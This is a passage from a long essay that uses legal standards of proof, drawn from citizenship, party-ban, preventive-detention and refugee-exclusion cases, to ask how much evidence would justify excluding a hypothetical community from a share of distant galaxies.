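Licensing systems routinely presume exclusion. For example, a company usually bears the burden of showing a regulator that a new drug is safe before selling it. The company can test the drug on a limited number of volunteers, and the regulator can withdraw approval if problems appear later. K has no comparable way to test what it would do with two hundred million galaxies, and its neighbours might be unable to take them back. A strict test is more attractive when mistakes may be irreversible, but hardly any claimant could pass one without a trial. Exclusion would also harm K's members, whereas a drug has no interests of its own.

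Citizenship is a closer comparison, because the applicants are people. In *Berenyi v. District Director, Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1967), a Hungarian doctor who had fled to the United States in 1956 swore that he had never been connected with the Communist Party. One government witness testified to seeing him at party meetings, and another to hearing him say he had joined. His wife denied it, and four other witnesses described his opposition to communism. The Supreme Court let stand a finding that he had lied, which disqualified him, and said an applicant must prove eligibility in every respect. It reasoned that the government should be careful about granting a status it cannot easily take away.

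People who already have citizenship receive much stronger protection. Schneiderman was an open and active Communist when the government tried to cancel his citizenship, twelve years after granting it. The Supreme Court required "clear, unequivocal, and convincing" evidence that he was not attached to the principles of the constitution when he became a citizen, and ruled in his favour. The legal questions in the two cases differed, but the avowed Communist kept his citizenship while the man who denied ever being one couldn't get it. The distinction still matters in practice. The Justice Department (2026) announced in October that it had gone to court to take citizenship from 40 people accused of serious offences.

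### Does it matter who already holds the galaxies?

Courts usually put the burden on whoever wants to change the present state of affairs, as the Supreme Court did in *Schaffer*. This rule gives no clear answer for unclaimed galaxies, because K wants to settle them and its neighbours want to impose a new prohibition, and both would change the present state of affairs. Carlsmith says that distant galaxies are not in any meaningful sense "ours", and compares a dispute over them to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land. Neither country already holds the land, so neither can use possession as a reason to demand proof from the other.

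If K had already settled its galaxies, excluding it would mean destroying homes and plans, and perhaps fighting a war. We can include these harms in the error costs without adding a separate presumption. If they made wrongful exclusion twice as bad as wrongful inclusion, the threshold for excluding K would rise from 50% to 67%. But if K were already torturing the minds it created, its possession of the galaxies would be a reason to act quickly, even though taking them back would be harder than refusing them in the first place.

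A separate rule for holders would also reward whoever arrived first. Suppose A, whose neighbours think it 12% likely to be abhorrent, has settled its galaxies and K has not. If applicants had to show that they were 95% likely to be harmless, K would fail, and so would A if it had to apply. It would be fairer to treat all communities as applicants until they have divided the galaxies. The judges would then have to choose a test that enough communities could pass, including their own.

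### Who can produce the evidence most cheaply?

Hay and Spier propose assigning the duty to produce evidence so as to minimise what the two sides spend on it. In their model, both sides know what the evidence shows. The side with the duty presents it only if it is favourable, and the other side presents nothing. K's neighbours would therefore have to pay for proof only if K were abhorrent, which has a probability of 30%, and K would have to pay only if it were harmless, which has a probability of 70%. The neighbours should have the duty if:

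0.3 × (neighbours' cost of proof) < 0.7 × (K's cost of proof)

The neighbours should bear the burden of proof unless proof costs them more than about 2.3 times what it costs K. If the judges know nothing about a claimant except that 5% of claimants are abhorrent, the burden passes to the claimant only if the neighbours' costs are more than 19 times the claimant's.

K can probably meet that condition for evidence about its plans, since it can open its archives while its neighbours would have to send spies. Everyone can see K's public conduct equally well, so the neighbours should keep the duty for evidence about that conduct. Neither side has special access to evidence about whether K's conduct would be intolerable.

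Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that when a dispute is about one party's conduct, putting the burden of proof on the other party gives the first party the strongest incentive to behave well before any dispute begins. One reason may be that people who must prove their own good conduct have to pay for the proof even when they have behaved well. This favours leaving the burden on K's neighbours, at least for conduct that K can still change.

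The judges could reconcile these considerations by separating access to evidence from the burden of persuasion. In *Schaffer*, the parents argued that the district should bear the burden because it knew more. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because the law already let parents see the school's records and get an independent assessment, in some cases at public expense. The judges could likewise require K's neighbours to persuade them that K is abhorrent, and require K to open its archives and admit inspectors. If K refused, the judges could count the refusal as evidence against it, after allowing for innocent reasons such as fear of persecution.

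Hay and Spier assume that evidence good enough to settle the question already exists and that somebody only has to present it. Even full access to K's archives might show only what its present members intend, but no record exists of what their descendants will want after controlling the galaxies for a million years.

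## Does the presumption of innocence protect groups or only persons?

The presumption of innocence developed in trials of individual people, but Community K is not a person. "K" can mean its members, the doctrine they share, or the organisation that would control the galaxies. Judges who presume K harmless need to know which of these they are protecting, because the same mistake could seriously wrong one and not affect another.

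### What makes a false conviction so bad

A false conviction most obviously harms the prisoner by taking away their liberty or life. The court also publicly condemns an innocent person, which is an injury even if the sentence is light. And a court that convicts to protect the public is using the prisoner for other people's safety.

| | A member of K | K as an organisation | K's doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
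| Loss of liberty or life | Loses a share of the galaxies, and perhaps a way of life | Loses power and property, but feels nothing | Loses nothing |
| False condemnation | Shares the stigma of an abhorrent community | Loses its reputation | Cannot be insulted, though believers can |
| Use for others' safety | Gives up a future to protect strangers | Matters only through its members, on most views | Does not apply |

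A doctrine cannot suffer or be wronged. Banning a book may wrong its author and readers, but not its ideas. The judges therefore owe K's doctrine no presumption of innocence, and may call it cruel as soon as they have good reason to think so. They would do wrong only if they treated that judgment as a verdict on everyone who believes the doctrine.

K's members can be wronged, though not in quite the way a prisoner can. If K has a billion members, exclusion deprives each of them of a fifth of a galaxy, but they keep their homes and their freedom, so the complaint about lost liberty is much weaker here than in a criminal court. The other two complaints carry over better, because other communities might turn away anyone who had belonged to K, and a member who would never have punished anybody would still lose a future for the sake of other people's safety.

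### Can an organisation be innocent?

An organisation can do things that most of its members oppose. Suppose K's rules require it to punish created minds if doing so is just and K can do it without starting a war, and suppose three leaders vote.

| | Is it just? | Can K avoid a war? | Should K do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First leader | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second leader | Yes | No | No |
| Third leader | No | Yes | No |
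| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the leaders vote on the two conditions and apply the rule, K builds prisons that two of the three oppose, but if they vote directly on the plan, K does not build them. Surveying K's members would therefore be a poor substitute for knowing how K makes decisions.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss cases like this in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, arguing that an organisation that forms judgements and acts on them is an agent, and that it can be responsible for what it does even when no single member is fully to blame. Stricter individualists reply that K's leaders chose its voting procedure and could change it, so they are to blame. But even List and Pettit don't give groups the moral standing of persons. They hold that something is good only if it is good for individual people or other sentient beings, so a group should have rights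 only where this benefits individuals.

Criminal law gives organisations some of a person's protections. American prosecutors must prove a company's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But an employee's crime is usually enough to convict the company if the employee committed it at work and partly for the company's benefit. A person can sometimes withhold records because they would be incriminating, but a company can't. K's judges could follow this precedent by letting individual members stay silent even if K itself had to open its archives.

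The high standard of proof for companies protects people too. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost disappeared. It had employed about 85,000 people, very few of whom had worked on Enron's accounts.

The philosopher Will Kymlicka defended some group rights in 1995, arguing that individuals need a secure culture to have meaningful choices. He supported protecting minorities from majority decisions, but was much more sceptical of letting a group restrict its own members. On this view K might claim a fair share of the galaxies, but not a right to punish people who leave or minds it creates. Kymlicka was mainly thinking of national minorities and immigrants, so a community formed around a creed may have a weaker claim. Chandran Kukathas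 had objected in 1992 that groups have no rights beyond their members' freedom to associate, and that members most need the freedom to leave.

Mulligan (2015) argues in *The Limits of Liberal Tolerance* that liberals should tolerate people who choose illiberal ways of life, but not states that prevent their citizens from choosing. To judge how free someone in an illiberal group is, Mulligan asks whether she has a fair right of exit and what happens to her if she changes her mind. With two hundred million galaxies, K would be more like a state than a congregation, and the minds it created in order to punish them would have no way to leave.

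### Banning a political party

Banning a political party is probably the closest legal practice to excluding K, because a court has to decide what the party would do with power, often before it has much.

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published guidelines on such bans in 1999. They reserve bans for parties that use or advocate violence to overthrow the democratic order. Wanting to change the constitution peacefully is not enough. A state must show that the party itself, not just some of its members, pursues these ends, and it should first consider milder measures. A court must decide after a fair and open hearing. K might escape a ban under this test, since it threatens no violence against its neighbours, but the guidelines were not written for a party that could create its own victims.

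The European Court of Human Rights set a less demanding test in *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003). Refah, an Islamist party, won about 22% of the vote in 1995 and led a coalition government from June 1996. The Turkish Constitutional Court dissolved it in January 1998 for being a centre of activities against secularism. Much of the evidence came from speeches. Refah's chairman, Necmettin Erbakan, had asked its MPs to consider whether change would come "harmoniously or by bloodshed", and one MP had said he wanted blood to flow. Refah replied that the prosecutor had quoted Erbakan out of context and never warned the party, and that it had since expelled three of the MPs concerned.

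The Strasbourg court found that the ban did not violate Refah's rights. According to the case summary on Lexploria, a legal database, the court asked whether there was plausible evidence of a sufficiently imminent risk to democracy, whether the party was answerable for the words and acts of its leaders and members, and whether these gave a clear picture of an undemocratic society that the party wanted. "Plausible evidence" sounds much weaker than proof beyond reasonable doubt. But the danger that Refah would gain power was real. A poll in January 1997 put its support at 38%, with a forecast that it might reach 67% in about four years.

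Refah's assets went to the Treasury. Erbakan and the two other leaders who brought the case lost their seats in parliament and could not join another party for five years. Three judges had called this disproportionate at an earlier stage of the case, in a dissent that Lexploria reproduces. Most of Refah's other MPs kept their seats. Many of its politicians moved to successor parties, one of which, the AKP, won the 2002 election. A ban on an organisation may achieve little if its members can regroup.

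One charge against Refah concerned Erbakan's proposal to let citizens choose which legal system to live under, so that each religious group could follow its own rules within a framework of general principles. The Turkish court thought this would divide citizens by religion and lead to theocracy. Giving each community its own galaxies is a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Both leave open what to do about people who disagree with the group they were born into.

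In *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted most of the case against the NPD, a far-right party. The court agreed that the party wanted to replace the constitution with an authoritarian state based on ethnicity and was working systematically towards that aim. But the judges unanimously refused to ban the party because they found no "specific and weighty indications" that it might succeed. The NPD had fewer than 6,000 members, had never established itself permanently in a state parliament, and had no coalition partners.

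The German court ruled that a party ban cannot be used to prohibit views or an ideology. The applicant has to prove that the party has anti-constitutional aims, that it works actively and systematically towards them, and that success at least appears possible. Leaders' conduct generally counts as the party's, but an ordinary member's conduct counts only if it expresses the party's political will. The court had been stricter with parties in 1956, when it banned the Communist Party and held that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no foreseeable chance of success.

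| | Venice Commission | Refah | NPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the party use or advocate violence? | Yes | No, but the court considered its leaders' remarks about force | No |
| How close must the danger be? | The party must pose a real danger | Sufficiently imminent | Success must appear possible |
| Must a ban be proportionate? | Yes | Yes | No separate test |
| Result | – | Ban upheld | Ban refused |

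The possibility of success is a very low threshold, but the evidence for it has to be concrete. K's judges would need to treat these two requirements separately. They could decide that a 9% chance of torture is enough to exclude K and still refuse to infer that probability from rumours.

The German court also requires the state to withdraw its informants from a party's leadership before applying for a ban. An earlier case against the NPD collapsed in 2003 because nobody could be sure how much of the evidence came from the state's own informants. If K's neighbours sent spies who rose to high office in K, the judges would have the same difficulty.

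After the 2017 ruling, Germany amended its constitution so that the court could cut off public funding to a party with such aims even if it had no chance of success. In January 2024 the court cut off funding to the NPD, by then called Die Heimat, for six years. Refusing K a share is more like withholding this money than banning a party, because K can still exist and preach. But a party without public funding can still raise donations, while K may have no other source of galaxies.

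### The debate over the AfD

Germany is now considering whether to seek a ban on a much stronger party, the far-right AfD. As of 6 December 2026, nobody had applied for one. Only the federal government or either chamber of the federal parliament can apply, and the court has banned just two parties in its 75 years, according to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026).

The domestic intelligence agency classified the whole AfD as a confirmed extremist organisation in May 2025. An administrative court in Cologne largely granted the party's request for interim relief in February 2026, and the main hearing is due to begin on 10 March 2027 (Bayerische Staatszeitung). *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss* (Knauth, 2026) reports that the federal and state interior ministers ended their December conference without agreeing on further steps. The state premiers meet on 10 December, and their chair, Gordon Schnieder,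 supports a working group to gather evidence that would stand up in court. Saxony's interior minister objects that the Cologne court is still deciding whether the evidence supports even the label "extremist", which is much easier to justify than a ban (Unternehmen-Heute, *Schnieder will Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe zu AfD-Verbot*).

The court would be unlikely to spare the AfD for being too weak. The party's candidate Ulrich Siegmund is standing for election as premier of Saxony-Anhalt on 8 December and could become its first head of a state government. A case would therefore depend mainly on the party's aims and on how far its extremists represent the whole party. n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026) describes two senior politicians who want a legal review but don't expect a ban on the whole party. German law allows the court to ban an independent part of a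 party without banning the whole, and K's judges could likewise exclude one province of K and admit the rest.

The German test treats a party's strength only as a reason to ban it, but strength also makes a mistaken ban worse. Wrongly banning the NPD would have harmed a few thousand members and its small electorate, whereas wrongly banning the AfD would deprive millions of voters of their choice. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* cites a May 2026 poll in which 47% of respondents opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

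### Members, dissenters and children

The judges should rule on K's organisation, because it would decide what happens in the galaxies. K's doctrine is evidence about those decisions. Individual members need a separate hearing only if they ask for a share elsewhere, and the judges shouldn't assume that everyone who belonged to K would do what K might have done.

Excluding K would harm its dissenters and children even if K were abhorrent. In an earlier example, a wrongful exclusion was worth −1, a wrongful inclusion −3 and both correct decisions 0, which gave a 25% threshold for exclusion. Suppose that 40% of K's members are dissenters or children, and that their losses count in full whatever K would do. A correct exclusion is then worth −0.4, and the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 2.6), or about 28%. K, with a 30% probability of being abhorrent, would still be excluded, but it would be admitted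 if dissenters and children made up more than two-thirds of its members.

The others could reduce this harm by offering dissenters and children an equally good future elsewhere. If the offer fully made up for their losses, the harm from a wrongful exclusion would be only 0.6 and the harm from a correct one would be zero, so the threshold would fall to 0.6/3.6, or about 17%. A generous right of exit therefore makes it easier to justify excluding the organisation. It could also make K more dangerous, because the people who left would be the ones most likely to restrain it.

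Children can't accept such an offer for themselves. Taking them from their parents to save them from K's doctrine would be a grave wrong, as it was when Australia and Canada removed Indigenous children from their families. It would be better to reserve a share for each child until they were old enough to choose. If the others admitted K instead, they would have to make sure its children could later leave, which would be hard to enforce across millions of galaxies.

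### Harmless because weak

The NPD escaped a ban because it was weak, and K may be just as weak before it receives its galaxies. Suppose that, without a share, K had only a 2% chance of ever being able to create minds, and that its intentions were independent of that ability. The probability that it would punish such minds would then be 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.6%, compared with 30% if it received a share.

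The German court had to assess the power the NPD already had or might gain. K's judges would hand out the power themselves, so the relevant figure is 30%. K's present weakness should count in its favour only if it would last after K received its share, for example because inspectors could permanently keep it from creating minds. Otherwise the judges would admit K because it was harmless, and admitting it would give it the means to do harm.

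K's weakness does matter to how the others should treat it after excluding it. Mulligan points out that refusing to tolerate something doesn't require eliminating it, and that the response should fit the offence. If K can't create minds without its galaxies, its neighbours have no reason to attack it or silence its preachers. They can let its members live by their creed, as long as K doesn't gain another means of building its prisons.

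## What do laws that restrain or exclude without a conviction show?

Community K has committed no known crime, so a criminal trial is an imperfect model for its case. States also lock people up to prevent future harm and refuse refugee status to some people whom no court has convicted. In both areas, courts have had to decide how much proof is enough.

### Why "clear and convincing"?

Frank Addington had been in and out of Texas mental hospitals for years when police arrested him in December 1975 for threatening to assault his mother. She asked a court to commit him indefinitely. At a six-day trial, the state presented evidence of delusions, threats and assaults, and two psychiatrists testified that he was probably dangerous. Addington admitted he was mentally ill but denied there was any substantial basis for calling him dangerous. The judge told the jury to look for "clear, unequivocal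 and convincing" evidence, and the jury found against him.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court required at least "clear and convincing" evidence, an intermediate standard that courts already used in some cases of fraud. The Court rejected both Addington's argument that the state should have had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt and the Texas Supreme Court's view that the ordinary civil standard was enough.

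The civil standard splits the risk of error about equally between the two sides. The court thought this was unfair to someone facing indefinite confinement, because a mistaken commitment could injure the patient much more than a mistaken release could harm the state. It also worried that jurors might commit a person over a few episodes of odd behaviour, which everyone shows sometimes.

But the court didn't think the criminal standard was necessary either. Texas committed people for treatment rather than punishment, and doctors, relatives and friends would have further chances to get a mistake corrected. Releasing someone who is seriously ill can also harm that person, whereas a guilty defendant usually benefits from an acquittal. Psychiatric diagnosis is also so uncertain that the state might never be able to prove dangerousness beyond reasonable doubt.

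Most of these reasons concern the costs of error. A needless commitment is less bad because it can be corrected later, and a mistaken release is worse because untreated patients suffer, so both reasons support a lower threshold. The uncertainty of psychiatry doesn't by itself support a lower threshold. If the evidence is weak, fewer people will meet any given threshold, which is a problem only if the state then commits too few people. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article on the case, argues that the court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt and left the unreliability of psychiatric opinion to experts and legislators.

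If wrongful exclusion is bad enough to justify a 91% threshold, weak evidence is a reason to admit K rather than to lower the threshold. K's judges may be tempted to lower it by the same argument, since nobody could prove beyond reasonable doubt what K will do with its galaxies.

### Before trial and after prison

*United States v. Salerno* (1987) concerned a 1984 federal law that let judges detain people awaiting trial for certain serious offences. The government had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would keep others reasonably safe. Anthony Salerno, whom prosecutors described as the boss of the Genovese crime family, argued that the law punished people before trial. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. It held that Congress had meant to prevent danger, not to punish, and noted that the accused had a prompt hearing, a lawyer and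 a right of appeal.

Justice Thurgood Marshall replied in dissent that if a jury acquitted such a defendant, the government would have to release them even if they were as dangerous as before. In his view, the detention therefore rested on an untested charge, which is not evidence of guilt.

K's judges could usefully borrow the requirement that no conditions of release would be enough. They could refuse to exclude K until they had asked whether inspections would protect the minds it created. Jellema reports that the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin would allow preventive detention only where no less intrusive measure could reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

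In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the US Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a law that let Kansas commit people after they had served their sentences. The law covered people whom a mental abnormality or personality disorder made likely to commit further sexual violence. Leroy Hendricks was about to leave prison after nearly ten years for molesting two boys. He testified that he couldn't control the urge to molest children when he was under stress, and that only his death would be sure to stop him. Kansas committed him with no fixed end date, but a court had to review the commitment every year. The Supreme Court said that dangerousness alone is ordinarily not enough to justify commitment, and that the state must also show something like a mental abnormality that makes it hard for the person to control their behaviour.

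All these laws required more than a prediction. Addington was mentally ill, Salerno faced a serious charge, and Hendricks had both a disorder and a criminal record. A proven act can also lower the standard for the rest of the case. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the US Supreme Court allowed defendants acquitted because of insanity to be committed indefinitely on the ordinary civil standard, partly because a finding beyond reasonable doubt that someone committed a criminal act is good evidence of danger. The defendants could seek release at a hearing within 50 days.

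K has no charge against it, no record and no illness. Its neighbours have only its doctrine and a forecast to go on, and none of these laws would have let a state detain anyone on those grounds alone. Exclusion takes less from K's members than detention takes from a prisoner, so weaker grounds might be enough. But the judges should recognise that excluding K on these grounds would go further than these courts did.

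### Proving a probability

Kansas required its jury to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that Hendricks was likely to offend again, but not that he would. John Monahan and David Wexler drew attention to such combinations in 1978. They argued that the state has to firmly prove the facts that place a person in a group with a known risk, such as their age, diagnosis and past crimes, but that the risk itself can be much lower than the certainty of those facts.

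Under another interpretation, which Jellema attributes to Fredrick Vars, the court must be at least 90% confident that the true risk is above 50%. Because risk estimates are imprecise, the estimate would have to be well above 50%. Vars calculated a threshold of 65% for one real assessment method. Slobogin suspects that such two-part standards are deceptive, since people hear "beyond reasonable doubt" and may not notice that the state only has to prove a moderate risk.

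Suppose K's judges have a threshold of 25%, and their best estimate, given everything they know, is 30%. They may still suspect that better evidence would move it to 10% or 50%. Jellema points out that such doubt gives as much reason to revise a probability upwards as downwards. If the judges have to decide now, the expected cost of each option depends only on the 30%, and demanding extra confidence amounts to raising the threshold. They may have good reasons to raise it, but if so, they should do it openly.

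They should also ask whether the estimate already includes a safety margin. The developers of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, a system for predicting reoffending, calibrated it to treat underestimates of risk as worse than overestimates. If K's accusers did the same and the judges then chose a low threshold because wrongful inclusion is so bad, the danger of wrongful inclusion would be counted against K twice.

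### Were the numbers chosen to fit?

Jellema's first threshold for the fictional institution was about 10%, based on counting a missed offender as ten times as bad as a needless detention. The revised values raised it to about 52%.

An obvious objection is that Jellema adjusted the values to get the wanted answer. The article gives evidence for this, since it proposes a standard of around 50% before calculating anything.

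In both of Jellema's calculations, a missed offender costs 1 and a correct detention is half as bad as a needless one. If a needless detention costs *f*, the four-outcome formula becomes:

threshold = *f* / (1 + *f*/2)

| Cost of a needless detention | Threshold | Someone 30% likely to offend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | Detain |
| 0.3 | 26% | Detain |
| 0.5 | 40% | Release |
| 0.7 | 52% | Release |
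| 1 | 67% | Release |

We can get almost any threshold up to 67% by choosing *f*, so we need a reason to accept the revision other than the threshold it produces.

Before assigning any values, Jellema's article lists the costs and benefits of each outcome and marks their rough size with one to three arrows. A needless detention takes away someone's liberty, stigmatises them, treats them unjustly and costs money, though it may also deter crime and reassure the public. A missed offender harms the victim and their family and makes the public feel less safe.

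If each arrow counts as one point, a needless detention scores −4, a missed offender −6, a correct detention −1 and a correct release 0. These scores give a threshold of 4/(4 + 5), or 44%. A correct detention gets one of its positive points for the crime it prevents, which Jellema says elsewhere we shouldn't count twice. Without that point, it scores −2 and the threshold rises to 50%.

On this count, a needless detention is two-thirds as bad as a missed offender, which is close to the revised value of 0.7 and far from the original 0.1. The ten-to-one ratio therefore conflicted with Jellema's own list as well as with the wanted answer. But the arrows are rough, and Jellema may have drawn them with a threshold of 50% in mind. If harm to the victim were given six arrows instead of three, the threshold would be 4/(4 + 7), or 36%. The list is a good reason to reject 10% but a weak reason to prefer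 50% to 36%.

K's judges could make a similar list. The harm to K's possible victims would probably outweigh everything else on it, so the threshold would depend even more on how many arrows the judges gave that entry.

### Mistakes that stay hidden

Suppose a state detains 100 people who are each 30% likely to commit a violent crime. On average, 70 of them would not have committed one, but none of the 70 can prove it, because the detention removes the chance to find out. If the state releases all 100, about 30 commit violent crimes, and everyone can see who made the mistake. An official who is blamed only for visible mistakes has no reason to avoid needless detentions, so the probability of violence that official requires before detaining someone falls to zero.

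Detainees' behavior in custody may not help them either. Good behavior may only reflect a lack of opportunity to behave badly, and a detainee who is furious about being held by mistake may look dangerous.

Court rulings occasionally expose such mistakes. After *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), New York had to move nearly a thousand patients out of its hospitals for the criminally insane, where it had kept them after their prison sentences ended. Most went to ordinary mental hospitals. The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for four years and found that fewer than 3% behaved violently enough to be sent back. This shows that hardly any of them had needed the most secure hospitals. It doesn't show how they would have behaved if they had been free all along, because many were middle-aged and most stayed in some hospital for a while.

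Regular reviews can shorten needless detentions that nobody can prevent. Jellema notes that this reduces the harm, but leaves reviews out of the calculation. Suppose that a review after six months frees half of the harmless detainees, and that the harm of detention is proportional to its length. If the others stay for the full two years, harmless detainees are held for an average of 15 months instead of 24. The harm of a needless detention falls from 0.7 to about 0.44, and the threshold falls from 52% to about 40%.

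Reviews also make mistakes. If the same review frees a fifth of the dangerous detainees, and the harm they would do is spread evenly over the two years, the threshold is about 44%. Someone with a 48% chance of offending would then be detained in a system with reviews but not in one without them. Adding reviews to protect detainees can therefore justify initially detaining more people.

Reviews work only if they produce new evidence. Doctors could watch a patient like Addington recover. But Hendricks would have no contact with children in an institution, so even after years in which he harmed none, reviewers would know little more about what he would do if released.

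If the others excluded K but reviewed the decision every century, they might find that its members had given up their doctrine, which would be real evidence. But they would have to keep K's share empty in the meantime, because a successful review would help K little if somebody else had already settled there.

### Serious reasons for considering

The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who flee persecution, but Article 1F denies refugee status to some of them because of what they have done. It applies if there are "serious reasons for considering" that a person has done any of the following:

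- committed a crime against peace, a war crime or a crime against humanity
- committed a serious non-political crime outside the country of refuge before being admitted there as a refugee
- been guilty of acts contrary to the purposes and principles of the United Nations.

A person can be excluded from refugee status under Article 1F without having been convicted of anything. Even an acquittal doesn't necessarily prevent exclusion, according to the Home Office's *Exclusion (Article 1F) and Article 33(2) of the Refugee Convention* (2022), which guides British asylum officials. The burden is on the state to show that Article 1F applies.

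Courts have had trouble placing "serious reasons" among the usual standards of proof. In *Ezokola v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada treated it as a separate standard, above mere suspicion but different from both the criminal and civil standards. The UK Supreme Court came closer to giving a number in *Al-Sirri v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2012). Al-Sirri, an Egyptian, had been charged in London over the 2001 murder of General Masoud in Afghanistan, but the criminal court dismissed the charge because the evidence was as consistent with his innocence as with his guilt. The Supreme Court held that serious reasons require strong or clear and credible evidence. It added that, in practice, officials are unlikely to have such reasons unless they are satisfied that the person is more likely than not to be guilty.

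Courts and scholars also agree that Article 1F should have a narrow scope. In *Al-Sirri*, the court adopted the UN refugee agency's view, set out in its *Guidelines on International Protection No. 5* (2003), that the clause on United Nations principles covers only extreme cases with an international dimension, such as crimes that can affect peace between states. *The Michigan Guidelines on the Exclusion of International Criminals* (2013), written by experts convened by the University of Michigan's Program in Refugee and Asylum Law, urge caution because denying protection to someone at risk of persecution is so serious.

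A threshold just above 50% is surprisingly low when the stakes for the refugee are so high. It implies that wrongly excluding a refugee is only about as bad as wrongly protecting a war criminal. The threshold may be this low partly because excluding someone from refugee status doesn't settle whether a state may deport them. The European Court of Justice pointed this out in *B and D* (2010), and also said that states may offer another form of protection. Britain, for example, will not send people back where the European Convention on Human Rights forbids it, and the Convention normally does so if they would face torture.

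The others could similarly reduce the harm of wrongly excluding K by guaranteeing its members' safety where they already live. This would justify a lower threshold than if exclusion left K exposed to hostile neighbours.

### Belonging is not enough

Both men in *B and D* had applied for asylum in Germany. B had supported an armed left-wing group in Turkey and received a second life sentence after confessing to killing a fellow prisoner suspected of being an informant. D had been a fighter and senior official in the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, before falling out with its leaders. Both organisations were on a European list of terrorist groups.

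The court held that officials cannot automatically exclude someone for belonging to a listed organisation, even if that person actively supported its armed struggle. Officials have to examine what the person did, what they knew, what position they held and what pressure they were under. They may presume that someone as senior as D shares responsibility for the group's acts, but they must still consider all relevant circumstances.

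The Canadian court reached a similar conclusion in the case of a government official. Rachidi Ekanza Ezokola had worked for the Democratic Republic of Congo since 1999 and led its mission to the United Nations in 2007. He resigned in January 2008 and fled to Canada, saying the government was corrupt and violent. The refugee board excluded him as complicit in the government's crimes against humanity, largely because he held a senior post and knew about the crimes.

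The Supreme Court of Canada rejected guilt by association. Ezokola could be excluded only if there were serious reasons for considering that he had made a voluntary, knowing and significant contribution to the government's crimes or criminal purpose. The court told a new panel of the board to consider the size and nature of the organisation, the part of it he worked in, his duties and rank, how long he stayed after learning of the crimes, how he was recruited, and whether he could have left. If a group has a "limited and brutal purpose", officials may more readily infer that a member knew of the purpose and contributed to it, but they must still examine that member's own role.

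The same rule would protect people who left K and applied to live elsewhere. Another community could turn away someone who had designed prisons for created minds, but not a musician who had only grown up with the doctrine. The rule would not protect K as a whole, because a member's innocence does not establish what the organisation will do.

### Punished for the past or feared for the future

A German appeal court thought that Article 1F should also guard against future danger, and that officials should weigh whether exclusion was proportionate in each case. The European Court of Justice disagreed on both points. It described exclusion as a penalty for past acts, meant for people who don't deserve protection and might otherwise use it to escape justice. A person can therefore be excluded without posing any present danger. The Home Office says exclusion is not punitive, but agrees that Article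 1F concerns past conduct.

Article 33(2) of the Refugee Convention deals with future danger. It allows a state to return refugees to a country where they face persecution if there are reasonable grounds for regarding them as a danger to the host state's security, or if they have been convicted of a particularly serious crime and are a danger to the community. The Convention requires less evidence of a threat to security than of a past crime, because "reasonable grounds" is a weaker standard than the "serious reasons" in Article 1F.

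Recent guidance keeps the distinction. The European Union Agency for Asylum's *Exclusion* (2026) lists only past crimes and acts as grounds for excluding someone from refugee status. For subsidiary protection, which covers people who face serious harm but don't qualify as refugees, it also lists danger to the community or to security. UK Visas and Immigration updated the British guidance in February 2026 because Parliament had amended the section that defines a "particularly serious crime" for Article 33(2).

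The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a second community once tortured minds it had created, but has since reformed so thoroughly that it is only 2% likely to do so again.

| | Chance of future torture | Prevention, with a 25% threshold | A rule like Article 1F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community K | 30% | Exclude | Admit |
| The reformed community | 2% | Admit | Exclude |

Someone who thinks that the reformed community has forfeited its share is claiming that it deserves to lose it, and no forecast of its conduct could refute that. The community would lose its share because of what it did, not because of the values it now holds. K has done nothing comparable, so even overwhelming evidence about its plans would not bring it under a rule like Article 1F. Its neighbours can't claim that K deserves to be excluded, so they can justify excluding it only by predicting what it would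 do.

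## Should the standard vary with severity, and be put in words or numbers?

A forecast about Community K could also support measures milder than exclusion, and a mild measure presumably needs weaker evidence than a harsh one. Courts do not officially adjust their standards this way. As Ross points out, the International Criminal Court uses the same standard of proof for war crimes as a local court uses for petty theft. English civil courts likewise use one standard to decide whether a hedge is overgrown and whether to take a child from its family. K's judges have to decide whether to use one threshold or several, and whether to express thresholds in words or as percentages.

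### One standard or several?

Lillquist argued that the standard of proof should vary from case to case, in the same 2002 article where his values for the four outcomes of a trial gave a threshold of 83%. Crimes range from making burglary tools to murder, and punishments from a fine to life in prison, so the harm done by a wrongful conviction or a wrongful acquittal varies too. He thought the vagueness of "beyond reasonable doubt" was useful because it lets jurors adjust the standard to the case.

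Jellema shows how much the threshold could vary even for a single kind of sanction. Monahan's comparison of a killing with three days of needless confinement gives a threshold of 9%, but the threshold is 91% if two years of needless confinement are ten times as bad as an assault that leaves the victim mostly unhurt. Even ratios of one to two and two to one give thresholds of 33% and 67%.

Severity can move the threshold in either direction. A harsher punishment makes a false conviction worse and raises the threshold, while a more dangerous crime makes a false acquittal worse and lowers it. Lillquist was especially worried about terrorism, where the possible harm can keep increasing beyond the point where the punishment reaches its legal maximum. Similarly, K can lose no more than its share, but some uses of that share would cause far more suffering than others. The judges would therefore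 need less evidence when they suspect worse conduct.

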